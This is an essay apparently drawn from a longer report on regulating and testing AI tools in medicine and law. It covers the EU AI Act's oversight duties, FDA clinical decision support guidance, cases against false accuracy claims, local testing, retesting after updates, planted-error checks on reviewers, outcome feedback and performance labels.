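Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Awareness may not be enough to resist the bias. The warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered people's opinion of a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce, and argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias.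 A company that sells a tool to a hospital can't control how many outputs the hospital expects each doctor to check.

Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". That is a fair criticism of how people might apply the Act, but regulators could interpret the Act more strictly. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the measured share of the system's errors that they catch would be good evidence of whether they can.

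The European Commission's *Article 15* also says providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This would help buyers compare systems, but the figure doesn't account for the people who review a system's output. Epic's first sepsis model also showed that such a figure can mislead buyers who don't know what the company counted.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will assess compliance. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education and credit. National Law Review gives the original date for these systems as 2 August 2026. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law,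 such as medical devices. The law also softened a separate staff-training duty, so organisations must support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then argue that replacing the underlying model isn't a significant change. The duties may not apply at all to a research tool sold to law firms, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in justice covers tools for courts.

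### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration uses the possibility of human review to help decide which software it regulates at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains when a tool for clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. The tool must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
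- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's notes or published guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The output should also alert the clinician to problems such as missing patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a similar program that predicts longer-term risk.

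The 2026 guidance is looser than the previous version in some ways. The FDA will now generally leave alone software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the agency also stopped considering automation bias and time pressure when deciding whether software merely supports a decision. But National Law Review notes that the agency will still consider the level of automation and time pressure when deciding whether clinicians can independently review the software's recommendations.

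The idea behind that criterion is sound. People caught most of the wrong answers when Irons and colleagues showed them the relevant paragraphs from a source. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and they may not do it. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study checked fewer than 10% of cited answers, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the planted errors. Time pressure can come from the workplace as well as from the illness, and excluding software for urgent decisions does not address workplace pressure.

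The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion that clinicians can check its recommendations. The agency could ask them to include wrong recommendations in those tests and report how many the clinicians caught. Otherwise, software can avoid an official review of its accuracy because clinicians could check its recommendations, even if they rarely do.

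### Action against false claims

Regulators can also act against companies whose advertising encourages too much trust. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes how the Texas attorney general alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024.

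Pieces must either explain its metrics clearly or have an auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

A hospital could hardly have checked the claim. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, it would have had to examine about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. A company might instead count the errors that clinicians report. But if clinicians notice and report only a quarter of all errors, the true rate will be four times the reported one. The figure also depends on whether the company counts errors per summary, per sentence or per fact. Requiring a company to define its metrics is therefore useful.

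The Federal Trade Commission has brought similar cases. In September 2024 it announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that the company hadn't tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Two months later, Evolv Technologies settled allegations that it had exaggerated how well its AI security scanners could detect weapons without flagging harmless items. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

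In December 2025 the Commission softened its approach to AI in at least one case by setting aside an order against Rytr, a writing assistant that customers could use to generate fake reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with the tool, so the Commission's action earlier that year over Workado's claim of 98% accuracy is a better guide to how it treats unsupported performance claims. The Workado action suggests that companies entering 2026 still had reason to fear such cases. States can act too, and California's case over the name "Autopilot" shows that a name can count as a misleading claim.

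Enforcement usually comes after customers have bought the product, and it works best against specific claims. Regulators have much less to challenge when a company puts a medical name on a general model and promises nothing about its accuracy, so buyers can't rely on regulators alone.

### Testing tools on local cases

A hospital or law firm can use its own past cases to compare a specialised tool with the general model its staff would otherwise use. The general model should have web search and sensible instructions, since a weak comparison would make almost any product look good.

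The test should also cover how much human review each tool needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026), a project led by the company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on clinical audits of 750 cases. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answers, and the method sends answers below a threshold to a human. The researchers choose the threshold using one set of cases, then test it on held-back cases.

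GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet's. At 10,000 audits a year, they would have to review 960 more answers with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet, a difference a buyer couldn't predict from the accuracy scores.

These figures depend on an assumed accuracy for the human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the tool and reviewers together would still meet the target. Suppose a tool handles 70 of 100 cases alone and gets 63 right. To get 85 right overall, reviewers must get 22 of the remaining 30 right, or 73%. The buyer can then test whether its staff manage this. They may not, because the tool sends them the cases on which its confidence is lowest. On such cases, people in the complementarity experiment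 mostly adopted the AI's wrong answers.

Comparing two tools properly takes a lot of work. A buyer would need roughly 700 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, though fewer if both tools tend to fail on the same cases. If an expert takes five minutes to mark each answer, marking both tools' answers would take about 117 hours. A small clinic can't do this alone, but several clinics could share a test. A test of 100 cases can expose a very bad tool, but it can't show that a tool is safe, because a tool that makes no dangerous errors in 100 cases could still make them up to about 3% of the time.

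Companies often object that tests miss what their products are for, as OpenEvidence and Thomson Reuters did. This objection is reasonable for a public benchmark, but much weaker for a test that uses the buyer's own questions and the product's normal interface. The choice of questions can still be unfair. If a hospital takes them all from its chatbot's records, the test will favour chatbots. The hospital could reduce this problem by also collecting questions that staff ask colleagues or look up in reference books, and by letting the company nominate some questions.

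A company may also argue that its product's main benefits are speed, privacy or easily checked sources. The buyer can measure how long staff take on a task and how often they open a source, and can examine the privacy terms.

### Testing again after updates

A test result applies only to the version tested. Chatrath and colleagues require a fresh set of cases if anyone changes the threshold after seeing the results. Changing the model is an even stronger reason to test again.

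A buyer can keep costs down by running the same 100 cases every month and having experts mark only the answers that have changed in substance. If an update makes eight right answers wrong and one wrong answer right, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.04, if gains and losses are equally likely). But models can give different answers even without an update, so the buyer should run each case several times to see how much the answers normally vary. It should also replace some cases regularly and keep the cases from the company, which could otherwise tune its product to them.

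Buyers can't always tell when a tool has changed and needs retesting. Feng and colleagues could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date. A contract could require version numbers and advance notice of major changes. Companies might object that this would delay improvements, including safety fixes. A hospital shouldn't keep running a dangerous version while it tests the replacement. It could accept urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards, but test other updates before staff use them.

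### Planting known errors

Testing the tool reveals *e* but not *c*. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, a supervisor can plant some and count how many they find. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Organisations could adapt the design of *Counting the Bandages* (2026), although it tested an AI reviewer, not people. The reviewer checked short briefs about companies' quarterly results, each with either no mistake or one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or one with its digits swapped. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so the researchers could measure how much it checked as well as whether it found any error. A hospital could record whether doctors open the sources behind an AI tool's answer.

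The catch rate for planted errors also helps a supervisor estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers flag 12 real errors in 1,000 outputs and catch 30% of the planted ones, the tool probably made about 40 real errors, of which 28 got through. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones, so reusing the tool's past mistakes is better than inventing new ones. The planted errors should also include omissions.

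About 100 planted errors would measure the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. The main danger is that someone acts on a planted error, so supervisors should use practice cases or make sure the errors can't reach a patient or a court. Practice cases are safer, but people may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Staff may also resent what feels like a trap, especially if managers use the results to discipline individuals. It would be fairer to tell staff about the planted errors in advance and report results only for the whole team. The warning might make staff more vigilant than usual, but that is a benefit if the planting continues.

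### Reporting outcomes to users

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied less on an adviser with a bad record only if they had learned the right answers. A hospital could therefore send doctors regular reports on how often a tool's answers turned out to be right. To produce these reports, it would have to compare the answers with later diagnoses or have experts check a sample. Using experts is probably cheaper and certainly faster.

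Feedback could backfire if it gave only a reassuring average. Participants who had learned that their adviser was good were more likely to accept its first mistake. Breaking the results down by type of question would be more useful. If a tool got 4 of 200 questions about adult doses wrong but 9 of 40 about children's doses, doctors would know to check the children's doses more carefully. The overall error rate of about 5% would hide that difference. Marking a random sample of answers also avoids relying on the errors that users happened to notice.

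A company may object that a bad outcome doesn't prove its tool was wrong. This is another reason to have experts judge the advice using only what was known at the time.

### Performance labels

Smaller buyers may have to rely on other people's tests. A short label, like the energy label on a fridge, is one way to present the results. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (*Bridging the Communication Gap*, 2025) showed 16 people with varying experience of AI prototype labels that compared two image-recognition models on qualities such as accuracy and energy use. People liked how simple the labels were and thought they would help non-experts make decisions, though some misunderstood parts of them.

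The interviewees' trust in the labels depended heavily on who issued them, and they disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify their own products. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The study was small, and five of the participants had worked with at least one of the researchers. It also recorded opinions about labels without testing whether people made better choices with them. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether labels increase trust in AI. More trust would be a poor measure of a label's success, since a good label should lower people's trust in a bad tool.

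A useful label for a medical assistant would identify the version, the date of the test, the type of cases and who marked the answers. It would give separate rates for harmful advice, serious omissions and refusals, alongside a current general model's results on the same cases. It could also include the share of errors that clinicians caught when using the tool. An independent body would have to pay for repeated tests, and companies would try to improve their scores on whatever the label measured. A single grade from A to G would be easier to read, but a doctor couldn't tell from it whether the tool was good at their particular task. The label would also need to expire, perhaps after only a few months, because otherwise a product could keep a good grade after its makers had replaced the model that was tested.
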